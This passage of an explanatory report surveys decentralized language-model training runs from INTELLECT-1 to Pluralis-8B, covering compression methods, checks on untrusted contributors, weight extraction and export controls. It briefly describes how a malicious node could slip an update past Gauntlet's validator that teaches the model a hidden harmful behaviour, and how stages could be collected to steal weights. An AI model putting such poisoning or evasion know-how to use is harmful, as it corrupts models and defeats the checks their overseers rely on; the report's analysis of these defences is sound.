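These comparisons cannot show how much quality the run lost by being decentralized, because the models also differ in size, data and training recipe, any of which could hide a loss or create an apparent one. Measuring the loss would require training the same 10-billion-parameter model on the same tokens in one data centre, with an exchange after every step. Prime Intellect had run this test at 1.1 billion parameters, where DiLoCo performed slightly worse. It did not repeat the test for INTELLECT-1, probably because the control run would have needed as much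 computation as the run itself. The row without exchanges in the table of exchange times is a baseline for speed only. The company's statement that INTELLECT-1 achieved performance "comparable" to data parallelism therefore rests on tests of small models and loose comparisons with other developers' models.

Later measurements suggest that the loss was real. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one DiLoCo node to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If that held for INTELLECT-1, which had between 4 and 14 nodes, its chips at 83 percent utilisation achieved a little over half of what they could have in one building.

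After pre-training, Arcee AI helped to turn the model into a chatbot. The partners ran 16 rounds of training on example answers and 8 on preferences between answers, then merged the best versions. They also used the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta. The score on the GSM8K maths benchmark rose from 8.1 to 38.6, slightly above the chat version of Llama 2 13B. This gain came from post-training, which relied partly on a model trained in a conventional data centre, so it is not evidence for decentralized pre-training.

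### Who did what

Prime Intellect wrote the training software, PRIME, and released it as open source. It also organised the run, showed its progress on a public dashboard and published the result under its own name. Seven of the technical report's twelve authors worked there. In its *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the company thanked Elie Bakouch of Hugging Face for work on the training data and Max Ryabinin, first author of the SWARM paper, for research advice.

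Thirty contributors supplied the computing power. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), the model card published with the weights, names 28, including the company itself. At least six are companies or established projects, among them Hugging Face, Arcee AI and the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of the others appear under online handles such as "mev_pete" and "washout_segment_0b", and readers cannot tell from the card who they are or which country they live in.

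Prime Intellect may know more about the contributors than it published. At the launch it asked people to contribute through its own platform, and said that using their own hardware would become easier later. A node needed eight H100s, which few private individuals own, and the nodes were in at most eight data centres. Many of the contributors probably paid for time on rented machines. If so, a pseudonym on the model card would not hide which machine was used, and the data centre and the platform would have records of who paid for it.

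Lidin and colleagues describe the run as permissioned, with whitelisted participants. The launch post invited "anyone" to take part, but a company decided which of the offered machines joined.

On 29 November 2024, Prime Intellect released the weights on Hugging Face, together with copies saved during training and the training data. Hugging Face had also contributed computing power to the model and employed one of its authors. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including for profit. It gives contributors no more rights than anyone else, unlike the shared ownership the company had planned in April.

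### Crossing borders

The run made about 930 exchanges, each of which updated the copies of the model in every participating country. A complete copy of the weights also crossed a border whenever a new node downloaded it from a node in another country. No weight control applied to these transfers, because the US framework came out only in January 2025. INTELLECT-1 showed that a cross-border run was technically possible at 10 billion parameters and how much time it took. It did not test whether such a run could evade a law, and its organisers did not try to hide it.

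Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, nevertheless saw a problem for governments. In his newsletter, Import AI (2024), he wrote that customers who rent 5,000 chips are fairly easy to track, but those who have 100 are much harder to track, and distributed training could let these smaller customers train advanced models too. He added that companies unable to buy enough chips because of export controls could pool what they had, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

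INTELLECT-1 is weak evidence for this because it never had more than 112 chips. A single customer of the small kind Clark had in mind could have trained the model alone, and faster. His argument concerns coalitions of many such customers, and the run had at most 14 nodes. It was also tiny by the standards of the leading laboratories. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 600 times as much computation, based on Clark's figures of 403 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

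The run also did not show that people who do not trust each other can train a model together. The safeguards in its published design dealt with crashes and slow connections. If a node had sent false numbers, the ring would have averaged them with the rest, and the corrupted result would have reached every copy of the model. Prime Intellect could accept that risk because it controlled who took part.

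## Training runs open to strangers, 2025–2026

Faster connections and smaller messages do not ensure that contributors send correct updates. INTELLECT-1's only safeguard against false updates was that Prime Intellect chose the participants. Runs that admit only approved contributors are called whitelisted. A permissionless run admits anyone who meets the technical requirements, and its organisers may know nothing about a contributor except a cryptographic address.

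Strangers can damage a run by mistake, for example by training an outdated copy of the model. Permissionless runs usually reward contributors, so others may seek payment for work they have not done. They can submit a copy of another node's update as their own, or register one machine several times and send the same update from each registration. A few may want to ruin the model, and one message can be enough. If 20 nodes average their updates and one sends numbers 1,000 times too large, the average contains an error 50 times the size of a normal update.

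An organiser could check an update by repeating the work behind it, but would then need as much computing power as the contributors. Requiring an exact match would also penalise a contributor who did better than instructed, for example by training on more text, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. In its next run, Prime Intellect avoided the problem by giving strangers only work that took little computing power to check. Nous Research kept a whitelist of contributors. The company Covenant AI let strangers send updates and judged each update by its effect on the model.

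### INTELLECT-2

In spring 2025 Prime Intellect ran reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained and released. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle in which outside nodes never send a gradient:

1. Relay servers send the current weights, a file of 62 gigabytes, to the outside nodes.
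2. The nodes generate answers to maths and programming problems, score them automatically and upload them.
3. Validators, which Prime Intellect trusts, check a sample of the uploads.
4. A trusted cluster of chips uses the accepted answers to update the weights, and the cycle starts again.

Each round required 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems. Sending out the weights took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second, but the outside nodes kept generating answers in the meantime with weights two or more steps old. In trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, answers from weights up to four steps old did not slow learning. The outside nodes did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the training cluster.

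Checking a text can take as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate it, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. While a node generates text, its software records a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1 percent. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model, recalculates the internal states and compares fingerprints. If the node used a different model, or rounded the weights to save memory, the fingerprints do not match.

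Other checks target subtler cheating. To stop nodes from picking easy problems, the software derives the choice of problems from the node's address and the step number, and a validator can repeat the calculation. A node might also cut answers short to save time, so each answer must reach the maximum length or stop at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1. Nodes do not know which uploads the validators will sample. If an upload fails, its sender incurs a penalty and loses its place in the run.

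The published checks on scores are weaker. Outside nodes run the generated programs themselves, and the paper describes only a check that the rewards they report fall within set bounds. It is not clear what would stop a node from marking a wrong answer as right.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It gained 0.1 points on the 2025 AIME and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues think QwQ-32B had little left to gain because Alibaba had already put it through extensive reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that strangers can do verifiable work for a training run, but it provides little evidence about whether they could produce a capable model without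 a company like Alibaba.

A company that trained a secret model this way would be giving its weights to strangers, possibly in other countries, at every step. The run relied on Prime Intellect's central servers, which invited the nodes, gave them tasks and had access to their internet addresses. The nodes could not see one another's addresses. Prime Intellect planned to replace these servers with a distributed hash table, the shared directory that Learning@home had used. Its report thanks 18 contributors, mostly by online handle, including "mev_pete", who had also contributed to INTELLECT-1.

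### Consilience and the DeMo optimiser

Nous Research wanted to pre-train a model from scratch, which requires nodes to exchange updates. Its network, Psyche, coordinates nodes through Solana, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly). Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the network as "censorship-resistant", presumably because no single operator could shut the ledger down. But Nous Research admitted only whitelisted participants to the training run for Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters.

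Consilience used an optimiser called DeMo, short for decoupled momentum optimization. Unlike DiLoCo, it exchanges updates after every step, so it has to make each one very small. Every node does the following:

- It adds its new gradient g to a running total e of everything that it has not yet sent: e ← β × e + g, where β is a number below 1 that makes old entries fade.
- It splits e into blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image files also use. The transform rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of waves, and a few of the waves usually account for most of the block.
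- It sends only the largest wave coefficients and subtracts what they represent from e.

The nodes average the coefficients, convert the result back into one number per weight and keep only the sign. Each weight then moves up or down by the same fixed amount. The method is called decoupled because each node keeps its own running total, which serves as momentum.

Training Consilience on about 1.2 trillion tokens took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran for their report on Covenant-72B. It scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25 because each question has four options. These results call for caution because the testers were building a rival model, had to use different software for Consilience's unusual architecture, and describe the run as still in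 progress. Still, something other than scale seems to have held the model back, though the comparison does not separate the effect of DeMo from those of the data and the training recipe.

### How Gauntlet judges an update

Covenant AI's researchers first worked under the name Templar AI. In 2025 they built Gauntlet, a system that scores contributors, pays them and decides whose updates enter the model. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards participants in its own tokens for AI-related work. A participant called a validator does the scoring, in rounds:

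1. For a few nodes, the validator measures the model's error L on a random sample of text D, before and after applying a small part of the node's update Δ. The score is L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D), where θ stands for the current weights and β is a small scaling factor. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the node scores 0.003. A harmful update gets a negative score.
2. These scores jump about from round to round, so the validator uses only their order. It feeds the order into a long-term rating of the kind that online games use to rank players.
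3. Each node has to train on text assigned to it for that round. The validator checks whether the node's update reduces the error more on that text than on random text. If so it records +1, and if not −1, and it keeps a moving average μ of the results. An honest node usually improves most on what it has just read, so its μ rises. A node that copied another's update has no such advantage, and its μ stays near zero.
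4. On a larger group of nodes, the validator runs quick checks. Updates have to arrive on time and in the right format, and the node's copy of the model has to be close to the validator's. To test this, the node sends two values from each of the model's tables of weights. Every failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row leave less than a quarter of it.
5. The final score is the rating multiplied by μ. The nodes with the highest scores contribute equally to the average, and the others contribute nothing.

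Payment grows with the square of a node's lead over the lowest-scoring node, so a lead of 2 points earns four times as much as a lead of 1. The designers wanted an owner of ten chips to run them as one strong node rather than ten weak ones. To limit sabotage, the software also rescales all updates to a similar size before averaging them, which would prevent most of the damage in the 20-node example.

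Templar AI tested Gauntlet by training a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval or identification, and each round used the 15 best updates. The model scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps, and the two differed by at most half a point on two other tests. Lidin and colleagues estimated that the participants processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the conventional model, so the Gauntlet run may have needed more text.

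Gauntlet's designers concede that a malicious node may escape detection, or do harm with one bad update before its score falls. The validator measures only the model's error on ordinary text, so an update that improved the model on that text while teaching it a hidden harmful behaviour would probably score well.

The system was also less decentralized than its use of a blockchain suggests. Bittensor can combine the judgments of several validators, each of which deposits tokens that it can lose if it acts dishonestly. In the 2025 run, anyone could contribute, but the validator with the largest deposit supplied the reference copy of the model and alone decided which updates to accept.

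### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Covenant AI, which later broke with Bittensor, reported a much larger run that used Gauntlet. The run trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Each node held the whole model, spread over at least eight Nvidia B200s, a newer and faster data-centre chip than the H100. As in DiLoCo, the nodes trained alone between exchanges of updates, here for 30 steps or 20 minutes at a time.

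SparseLoCo, the optimiser, combines DiLoCo's separate training with the compression methods described earlier. Node r starts a round from the shared weights θ and ends it with its own weights θᵣ. It then calculates

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ ← β × eᵣ + Δᵣ − Sᵣ

Δᵣ is the pseudo-gradient and eᵣ the record of what the node has not yet sent. Top-k keeps the largest values, Q rounds them to 2 bits, and Sᵣ is the message. With R contributors, every node then makes the same update:

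θ ← θ − α × (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_R) ÷ R

The organisers set β, which multiplies the old record, to 0.95 and α, which multiplies the new change, to 1. Suppose the record for one weight is 0.010 and the new change is 0.002. The node calculates 0.95 × 0.010 + 0.002 = 0.0115. If this is one of the largest values in its group, the node sends a rounded version and keeps the rounding error. If not, it stores 0.0115 for the next round. This loses a little more than basic error feedback, because 5 percent of the record fades every round.

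A node that selected the largest values from the entire model would need 37 bits to give the position of each one. SparseLoCo instead divides the weights into groups of 4,096 and keeps the 64 largest values in each. Since 4,096 is 2¹², a position within a group takes only 12 bits. The message for a group is therefore

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits,

against 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits for the full values. That is 146 times smaller. For the whole model, a node sends about 2 gigabytes instead of 291. Because it does so once every 30 steps, the saving against a full exchange at every step is about 4,400-fold, compared with 400-fold in INTELLECT-1.

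*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, tested it on models much smaller than Covenant-72B. On a 2-billion-parameter model trained across 16 nodes, SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo when the nodes sent 6.25 percent of the values. In the Covenant-72B run, they sent 1.56 percent.

Lidin and colleagues state that no node used more than 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads, that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, and that the chips were therefore busy 94.5 percent of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile. At those speeds, uploading a 2-gigabyte update takes about 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other nodes takes about ten minutes. The 70-second average would fit if the speeds were in megabytes, which are eight times larger, but the nodes would then have had connections of several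 gigabits per second, much faster than ordinary home internet. If the speeds are right as printed, the chips would have been busy only about 60 percent of the time.

Traffic per node in Covenant-72B also grows as more nodes take part. Every node downloads every accepted update, so each extra contributor adds 2 gigabytes to everyone else's download. In INTELLECT-1's ring, traffic per node hardly depended on the number of nodes. Covenant-72B's organisers capped contributors at 20 per round.

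On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates and Gauntlet accepted 16.9. At least 70 different participants contributed over the run, which took 6,190 rounds, or about three months if every round lasted 21 minutes. The organisers did not choose who took part, but they had to supervise the run throughout and adjust the plan. Participation was lower than expected, so they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to reach the intended amount of text. When progress stalled late in the run, they cut α to 0.65.

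### What Covenant-72B achieved

The usual rule gives the size of the run:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is about eight times the compute used to train INTELLECT-1, and less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the Chinese draft rules. The table compares Covenant-72B with the earlier decentralized models and two models trained in data centres: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The scores, from Lidin and colleagues, are percentages of correct answers. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

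| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
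| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performs far better than the earlier decentralized models and about as well as K2, which took slightly more computation to train. It scores higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU and an easier version of the ARC test, but lower on the other five benchmarks. This is a respectable result for a run open to strangers, since Llama 2 70B took about 1.8 times as much computation.

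The comparison is a weaker measure of how much decentralization reduces model quality. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B, like INTELLECT-1, benefited from newer training data. Covenant-72B also took the lead on MMLU only in a final phase of training on selected material, including instructions, computer code and mathematics. That phase covered 14.2 billion tokens, or 1.3 percent of the total, and raised the model's score from 62.5, below both data-centre models, to 67.1.

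Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled". They report that SparseLoCo also improved some of these scores compared with conventional training on the same data, but only in small experiments. As with INTELLECT-1, nobody did a control run at full size, so the loss in quality from decentralization remains unknown.

The chat version's results were similar. Covenant AI made this version by training the finished model, outside the network, on another 14.8 billion tokens of example conversations. It beat the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2 70B on following instructions and on competition mathematics. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, it scored 63.9, against 79.0 for K2 and 52.2 for Llama 2 70B. It scored lowest of the three on a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories.

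### How open the run was

Gauntlet let anyone register for Covenant-72B without approval, but the cost of the hardware kept most people out. Each node needed eight B200s because it had to store and train a model with 72.7 billion parameters. At the cap of 20 contributors, the run combined at least 160 B200s. In practice, contributors had to be companies or people able to rent data-centre machines.

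Participants exchanged all their updates through Cloudflare, a US internet company. They uploaded each update to its storage and posted the location on the blockchain so that the validator and the other nodes could download it. This avoided direct connections between strangers' machines and gave each update a reliable time stamp. It also meant that Cloudflare could have stopped the exchanges, or that a court could have ordered it to. The interruption might have been short, because Gauntlet's storage follows a common standard that other cloud companies support, and the participants could have moved elsewhere. Still, a government could have intervened through Cloudflare without identifying a single contributor.

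Covenant AI published the weights, including copies saved during training, under the Apache licence. Every participant who had stayed in sync with the run already had them, as in any data-parallel training.

### A claim to an earlier and larger run

0G Labs, a blockchain company, soon challenged Covenant-72B's status as the largest decentralized run. In a press release of 24 March 2026, the company said that it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and called it the largest decentralized AI model on record (0G Labs, 2026). It said the training ran across distributed nodes on "standard consumer bandwidth".

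The experiment in *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) appears to have been a simulation of decentralized training on a cluster. Six of the researchers were from a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile and three were from 0G Labs. They used 20 machines with eight Nvidia A800 chips each and imitated a slow network by using software to limit connections to 1 gigabit per second, but only for traffic between copies of the model. The paper does not mention independently owned machines or training over the internet.

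The experiment did not produce a finished model. It ran for 4,000 steps on Wikipedia text, at 3,728 tokens per second. At that speed, training on Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about nine years. The final loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary data parallelism. Qi and colleagues describe the difference as negligible, but it corresponds to a perplexity of 67 instead of 49, and both values are those of a model early in training.

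DiLoCoX splits the model between chips, so no chip has to hold all of it. Nodes also continue training while they exchange updates, and apply each average one round late. Together with compression, this made training 357 times as fast as exchanging full gradients over the same slow connection, but it increased the error. Without the overlap between training and exchange, the error fell to 4.15 and the speed to 2,197 tokens per second. Without compression, the error was 4.02 and the speed 1,168 tokens per second.

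In its release, 0G also called the research peer-reviewed, although it cited only a preprint. The company said it had begun retraining the model in public and would release the weights, checkpoints and benchmark results. That would let outsiders test the claim, but it does not make the 2025 experiment a decentralized run. In July 2026, *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a Fair Observer opinion article in favour of decentralized training, still listed a 72-billion-parameter model as the record holder for parameter count.

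### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT, a 2026 project, is meant for the private computer owners whom Covenant-72B's hardware requirement excluded. Participants install a program, download a common set of starting weights and train them together. *Crowd-v1*, the card published with the first model, lists 657,787,392 parameters, less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's count, but elsewhere gives the number as about 502 million. The larger figure exactly matches the total calculated from the model's listed dimensions. The smaller one would fit a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of the listed 151,669, so it is probably left over from an earlier version.

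CrowdGPT's model is small enough that home connections are just about sufficient for training. Exchanging uncompressed gradients at 60 megabits per second would take about 12 minutes, so the low-communication methods of 2023 would be enough to make training practical. The published weights, however, are random numbers that the project generated as a common starting point. According to the model card, the model cannot produce coherent text until participants have trained it, and the card includes no test results. The project has a public coordinator, but the card's suggested citation gives only an online handle, "Vxtzq", and the card does not disclose a legal identity.

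## Networks in which no participant holds the whole model, 2025–2026

CrowdGPT's model is small enough to fit on a home computer. Pluralis Research, which published Long's essay on decentralized training, instead splits a larger model so that each computer holds only a few of its layers. SWARM used this method, called pipeline parallelism, in 2023. The computers pass activations and their gradients to one another. A participant who saves everything their machine receives still has only part of the weights.

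Dividing the work of training does not always keep participants from holding the whole model. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model on 16 machines over the internet. Each machine trained only its own share of the experts, which cut the memory it needed from 55 to 35 gigabytes. But it stored a frozen copy of all the other experts, so it had the entire model after every exchange. Pluralis-8B, the main Pluralis run, divided the model further.

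| Run | Parameters | Part that a node trains | Part that a node stores | Smallest node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | whole model | whole model | eight H100s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | whole model | whole model | eight B200s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 billion | some experts and the shared parts | whole model | one chip with 48 GB |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 4 of 32 layers | 4 of 32 layers | one chip with 24 GB |

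### Compressing the activations

Activations take a long time to send over an internet connection. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to that list. In Pluralis-8B, the list has 5,120 numbers and a passage has 4,096 tokens, so at 32 bits per number, the activations for one passage total 671 megabits. Sending them at 200 megabits per second takes 3.4 seconds, while a typical node needed only about 0.3 seconds for its calculation.

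*Protocol Models*, a 2025 paper that Pluralis' *What is Agora?* names as a foundation of the company's system, introduced a way to shrink these messages about 100-fold. It allows the layers to change a token's list only along a small number of fixed directions, the same for the whole model. In Pluralis-8B there are about 51. A node can then describe everything the layers have added with 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120. If X stands for the activations, P for the parts that both nodes already know (such as the numbers that mark a token's position) and U for the table of directions, the sender transmits

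Y = (X − P) × U

and the receiver recovers

X = Y × Uᵀ + P.

The recovery is exact because no layer can add anything outside those directions, but this restriction makes the model less flexible. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable weights, and the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. In a 10,000-step test with about 1 billion parameters, the restricted model learned as well as a reference model trained in one cluster.

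### Agora and Pluralis-8B

Pluralis first used the method in public in September 2025, on Node0-7.5B, which processed 36.6 billion tokens. By the usual rule, that is about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A much longer run followed from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on a new system, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe in detail. They divided Pluralis-8B into seven stages, each a block of successive layers with several nodes holding copies of it. Training went as follows:

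1. A routing program, called a trainer, sends a passage of text to a node in the first stage. Trainers hold no weights and need no graphics chip.
2. The node returns its activations to the trainer, which forwards them to a node in the next stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the error.
3. The trainer goes back through the same nodes in reverse order. It gives each node its original input and the gradient from the stage after it. The node works out the gradient of its own weights and keeps it.
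4. When the nodes of a stage have together processed 2,048 passages, each one adjusts its weights using only the gradients it has collected itself.
5. Every 20 steps, the nodes of a stage average 5 percent of their weights in the background while training continues. They take a different 5 percent each time, so they average every weight once in 400 steps.

Because of this occasional averaging, copies of a stage are never quite identical, so a passage has to return through the same nodes it came through. When the team let the backward pass go to any node in the stage, a 1-billion-parameter model was clearly worse after 8,000 steps.

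Training on 500 billion tokens took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B. The 330 contributor nodes belonged to 176 operators, many of them unknown to Pluralis. Each node needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Pluralis excluded the most powerful data-centre chips to show that the system could do without them, and 55 percent of the nodes used an RTX 4090 or 5090, both gaming cards. Few of these machines were ordinary home computers. The median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory and downloaded at 703 megabits per second, which suggests that many contributors rented servers fitted with consumer cards.

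Pluralis also did much of the work itself. Only its own nodes took part in the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps. After that it admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, all in the five middle stages. It kept the first and last stages for itself, and these accounted for 30 percent of the network's computing capacity in a stable stretch of the run. It also ran 4 of the 16 or so nodes in each middle stage. If those were about as powerful as the others, Pluralis supplied nearly half of the network's capacity.

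### Efficiency, failures and the reference run

The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for the peak speed of the chips, this was 63 percent of what a cluster of H100s achieves when training a model of similar size. Chips in the middle stages were busy less than half of the time, compared with more than 80 percent in the stages that Pluralis ran alone. Part of this gap was deliberate, because the team kept spare capacity in the middle stages to cover for participants who left. Bandwidth above the required minimum made no difference, but nodes with the longest delays completed about 40 percent fewer batches than those with the shortest, although the nodes with long delays also tended to have weaker cards.

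Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Throughput fell noticeably around step 38,000, when one stage lost many of its machines. The model's error rose briefly around step 40,000, after a large group of contributors left at once, but the model recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Contributors often missed part of an averaging round, which left some of their weights out of date. To limit the damage, Pluralis let only its own nodes calculate the averages, and any node that failed two rounds out of three shut itself down. In deliberate tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 percent of the nodes completed each round, and sped up again after the faulty nodes left.

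Unlike the organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the Pluralis team trained a reference model of the same size on a dedicated cluster. Its error was slightly lower than that of Pluralis-8B at the same point in training, but the team stopped it after 27,000 steps. Because the reference used the same restricted activations and partial averaging, the gap measures the harm from unreliable and unequal machines but not from the compression methods. Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41, a perplexity of about 11. Avraham and colleagues judge it by this figure and give no scores on tests such as MMLU, so its quality is hard to compare with that of the earlier decentralized models.

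### Who had the complete weights

Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages and saved every stage to cloud storage every 500 steps, so it held the full weights. The contributors did not, because they never received the first or last stage. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", which is true only of the contributors. The team acknowledges elsewhere that "this run was not decentralized", because it depended on specific Pluralis nodes.

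A server run by Pluralis also decided who could join. It checked each machine, assigned it to a stage and issued a signed credential. Other nodes would refuse to connect to a machine without one. The credentials soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a node by not renewing its credential. A later run, Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, removed one central element by letting nodes pass activations directly to one another. It covered 62.4 billion tokens and was mainly a test of the system.

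So far, Pluralis has apparently not released the weights of Pluralis-8B. Neither the technical report nor the company's list of past runs includes a download link for the model. The code and the training data, a collection of web text called FineWeb-Edu, are public, so the release is close to the reverse of an open-weight model. In *A Third Path*, Pluralis' founder complains that open-source AI depends on large corporations giving weights away, and promises a "truly open-source" alternative.

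### Unextractable Protocol Models

Keeping the weights private has a commercial purpose. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that nobody will fund large collaborative training runs unless contributors can earn money from the model afterwards. Contributors can charge for access only if no participant can obtain a full copy of the model.

Splitting the model into stages does not ensure this. An attacker can take part, copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under a new name until he has them all. Suppose he controls a share p of the nodes, and the network has S stages with R copies each. After T rounds of reassignment, his chance of having seen every stage is roughly

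(p × R × T)^S.

In a network of 1,000 nodes, with 20 stages of 50 copies each, an attacker with 2 nodes has p × R = 0.1, so the approximation reaches 1 after ten rounds. In practice the attacker would need several times as many rounds, but a run lasting weeks would offer far more. Something similar could have happened in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, since Pluralis admitted 106 clients more than once.

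The defence is to keep changing the stages in ways that cancel out. As a simplified example, suppose one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 2, so together they multiply it by 12. The nodes pick a random number, say 5, then multiply the first factor by it and divide the second by it. The factors become 30 and 0.4, and their product is still 12. Next the nodes pick 4, and the factors become 120 and 0.1. A thief who copied the first stage at 30 and the second at 0.1 gets 3 instead of 12. In the real system the factors are large tables of weights, the random numbers are matrices, and the nodes discard each matrix after using it. Copied stages fit together only if they were copied at the same moment.

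With this protection, the chance of collecting a usable set in a Transformer falls to about

(T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S.

The 3 accounts for a thief still being able to match stages copied very close together in time. For the same attacker, with a change every 30 seconds for 40 days, the result is about 4 in a million.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two existing models with 0.5 and about 1 billion parameters. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01, but lower precision requires extra care to keep rounding errors from building up. A change every 30 seconds made the models 3 percent slower to use and increased chip memory use by 10 percent. During training, it took 1.6 percent more time. They also tried to repair mismatched stages with further training, which took at least 60 percent of the text needed to train from scratch.

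Even with this protection, an attacker can save up to 40 percent of the training text, which is valuable if he can afford to train on the rest. The tests covered only small models, and the method requires a compatible optimiser. AdamW, which Pluralis-8B used, scales the change to each weight separately, so it may not be compatible. Avraham and colleagues do not mention using the protection in the Pluralis-8B run.

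The formula is also useful only against a small attacker. When nearly all nodes are in use, p × R is the number of the attacker's nodes divided by the number of stages, so the formula offers no assurance once the attacker has a third as many nodes as there are stages. That is 7 of the 1,000 nodes in the example, or 3 nodes in a seven-stage network like Agora. The approximation overstates such an attacker's chances, but Long and colleagues assume that no attacker or coalition comes close to the computing power of the whole network.

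### Can a model in pieces be exported?

In a data-parallel run, the complete weights enter every participating country. In a network like Agora, weights still cross borders, but only in parts. A contributor who joined Pluralis-8B downloaded about 0.9 billion weights, roughly a tenth of the model. In each averaging round, the contributor's node sent about 45 million weights to Pluralis and received the averages back. Whether this counts as an export depends on how a weight control defines what it restricts.

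If the rule covers only complete models, no contributor received anything restricted. But such a rule would be easy to evade even without a decentralized network, because a company could send a model abroad in two files to two recipients. An effective rule would have to cover parts as well, or treat related shipments as one. Every new node abroad and every averaging round would then involve a controlled transfer, and an organiser would need permission before the run began. The objection is that a tenth of a model cannot produce a sentence by itself, so a licence for each part would restrict something useless to its recipient.

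That objection is weaker if the recipients are considered together. If seven people in one country each held a different stage of a seven-stage model, the whole model would be in that country, and its government could order them to hand over their parts. The changes Long and colleagues propose would not prevent this, because stages copied at the same moment fit together. Their assumption that an attacker controls few nodes is reasonable for an anonymous thief but less so for a state with legal power over a large share of the participants.

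The problem is still hypothetical, because training Pluralis-8B took only about 1/3,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the Chinese draft. If a larger network of this kind existed and never released its weights, outsiders could use the model only by sending it requests, much as they use a company's closed model. Weight controls would then barely apply to users and would mainly affect the nodes abroad that run the model. To restrict use, a government would need rules on access to the service or on the hardware behind it.

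A service that charges for access also needs a way to admit nodes, collect payments and refuse customers. In Pluralis-8B the company controlled admission, so a government could have ordered it to exclude nodes in certain countries. Avraham and colleagues want a future protocol to work without central orchestration, which would remove that means of control if they succeed. Even then, the model would be easier to withdraw than one with published weights, because it would stop working if all the nodes holding any one stage went offline and nobody had saved a copy of that stage.

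## Whether decentralized runs can reach frontier scale

Governments aim weight controls at the most capable models, which have come from the largest training runs, so the size decentralized runs can reach matters to them as much as whether such runs work at all. In a detailed analysis published on 29 December 2025, the AI research institute Epoch AI judged that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, the size of the leading laboratories' largest runs. But it thought decentralized developers were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

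### A thousandfold gap

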